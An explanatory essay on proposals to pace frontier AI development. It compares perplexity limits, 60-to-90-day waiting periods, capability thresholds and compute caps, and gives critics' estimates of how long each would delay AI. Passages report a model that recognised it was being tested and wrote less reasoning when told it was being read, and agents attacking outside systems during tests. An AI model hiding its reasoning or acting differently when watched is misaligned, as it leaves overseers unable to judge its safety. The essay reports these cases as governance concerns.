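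More efficient training methods let developers build more capable models within a FLOP limit. A perplexity limit has the advantage that developers still have to stop at the same quality of prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity a much better guide than compute alone for this reason.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each capability threshold,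 companies would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards. The test at the first threshold would be whether people could still monitor the models.

### Waiting periods and capability thresholds

Amodei (2026) published his own proposals on the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still opposes a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

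The speed limit is a waiting period after a company trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities". The company could not use that model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

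Faster progress makes a waiting period more restrictive, the opposite of its effect on a fixed cap. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, a 60-day wait would mean that the newest model had about 1.6 times as much effective compute as the one researchers could use. If the growth rate doubled on a logarithmic scale, to 225-fold a year, the newest model would have 2.4 times as much.

| Waiting period | Gap at 15-fold growth a year | Gap at 225-fold growth a year |
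|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 60 days | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| 90 days | 1.9× | 3.8× |
| 9 months | 7.6× | 58× |

The faster case may be plausible. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI as they would have without it.

The rule must define when training ends, which is difficult if a company keeps updating its models. A reader of the August proposals raised this difficulty with the nine-month delay. The same reader worried that companies would build up capabilities for months without learning how well-aligned the models were in real use. Anthropic's version partly avoids this problem because it exempts safety research.

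Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, before release and during training or internal use. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints at which a company whose model had reached a given capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before going further.

Eli Lifland, another of the August researchers, reads Amodei as preferring such thresholds to caps on R&D compute, and disagrees with that preference in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). None of the five headings in Amodei's essay mentions a compute cap, which is consistent with Lifland's reading but isn't an argument against a cap.

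| Proposal | Figures given | Who would decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | None for the limit | Developers, by agreement | The first limit and when it would start |
| Altman and Brockman | None | Developers, by agreement | The first limit, who would verify it, and penalties |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days | Government agency | What counts as "significantly greater capabilities" |

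The first two gaps come from Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Diario TI adds that Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, so the main dispute is over whether companies or the law should set the limits. Even a voluntary agreement might need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

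### How well the measurements would work

Perplexity doesn't capture much of the recent progress in AI. Mowshowitz points out that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 predicted text only slightly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Its large gains came mostly from post-training and reasoning. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists this weakness himself and would use other measurements as well.

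The scores are also hard to compare across companies. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model's tokens average four characters and its log-perplexity is 0.8, while another's tokens average five characters and its log-perplexity is 1.0. Both models average 0.2 per character, so they predict the text equally well even though the first has the better score.

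A regulator could solve that part of the problem by measuring per character. It would also need a common test text, because OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't see, and other companies' models would have had different training on that kind of material. If the regulator published the text, companies could train on it, but keeping it secret would require the regulator's staff to run the tests inside each company.

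Any target also gives companies a reason to improve whatever it doesn't count. Under a perplexity limit, they would put more of their compute into reinforcement learning and reasoning. Under a benchmark index, they could hold back the results of their best internal models or avoid training for the skills in the index. The August researchers suggest private benchmarks and outside tests of internal models to make this harder.

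A FLOP limit can apply before a model is built, but a test of dangerous abilities can only come afterwards. A perplexity limit falls between the two, because developers can measure perplexity repeatedly during training and stop when it nears the limit. But post-training can add abilities after those measurements. Models can also attack outside systems while being tested, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face.

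Safety is the hardest thing to measure. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half the time that researchers were testing it. When the researchers told it someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less of its reasoning. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, but the company released it. A rule would have stopped the release if it required proof of safety, but not if it required proof of danger.

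Written assessments cannot replace good tests. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but thinks an unwilling company could easily satisfy the wording of such a requirement. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one of its own.

### Too weak or too powerful

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's proposals are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. If all progress stopped for 14 days after each one, Anthropic's rule would delay that point by 84 days. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

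Both figures are generous, because researchers can keep making progress with the previous model during the wait. In Lifland's model, waits of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small, delayed the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day rule delayed these by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training gained only 2 or 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

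In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, a 90-day wait would add less than six months. Amodei would then need a much longer wait, or much more time from his other measures, to get the delay he wants.

He replies that the 14 days are a first step and that Anthropic may lengthen them. He also argues that a full stop would let authoritarian governments build powerful AI first. Häggström answers that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slower development, more than the American lead over China allows. He therefore wants a pause in AI research while the United States tries to negotiate an international agreement. He still considers the 14-day rule worth having, partly as practice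 for longer waits.

Other critics fear the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never addressed how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

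Officials who can block models on safety grounds could also use that power to punish a company the government disliked. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he prefers such disputes to letting companies judge themselves. A waiting period or a compute share would give officials less discretion, since an auditor could check a date or a percentage without deciding whether a model was safe.

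The worry about newcomers is weaker for these rules. The waiting period would apply to companies whose models advanced the frontier, so it would hold back the leaders and help followers catch up. Risk reports and resident evaluators would be more of a burden for a small company, unless the law exempted companies below a certain size.

People also disagree about whether the American government could act in time. The August researchers claimed that it could already require pacing with little preparation. A reader answered that no existing law clearly allowed this, and that a new law and its rules would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the September 2001 attacks and during the pandemic. Either way, drafting a law before an emergency would save time.

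### Compute as a backstop

If capability and safety could be measured reliably, a compute cap would add little and could block safe work. While measurements remain unreliable, the case for keeping a cap depends on how much it would slow AI progress.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that progress would be about six times slower if a company had a tenth of its R&D compute during the period when AI rapidly improves itself, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. A year of progress would then take about six years. Cutting capability research from half of a company's compute to 5 percent is also a tenfold reduction, so it could gain years, whereas Amodei's waiting period would gain months.

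*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that growth in compute matters as much as the amount. It measures an AI system's capability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take humans. In the paper's theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A cap that limited research to 5 percent of a company's compute would set the company back once, after which its research compute would grow as fast as its total. A cap at a fixed amount would stop research compute from growing, and in the model the time horizon would eventually stop growing too.

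Neither result comes from observing a real limit. The time-horizon model assumes that finding better methods requires growing amounts of compute for experiments, which rules out AI systems speeding up progress through software alone. If AI systems can do this, a compute cap would slow progress less than the model predicts.

One reasonable option is to combine a percentage limit with a fixed ceiling. A company with 2 × 10^28 FLOP a year could use 5 percent, or 10^27, for capability research, but no company could use more than 2 × 10^27. The ceiling would have no effect on this company until its total compute doubled. After that, its research allowance would not grow until officials had evidence that more was safe. Calero would also limit each training run in case companies hid some of their research.

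Such a ceiling would still loosen as methods improved, so officials would have to lower it periodically. But the ceiling and the measurements would fail for different reasons. A new training method would weaken the ceiling but show up in a good capability index. A model that behaved well only during tests could mislead its evaluators without changing the number of FLOP its developer had used.
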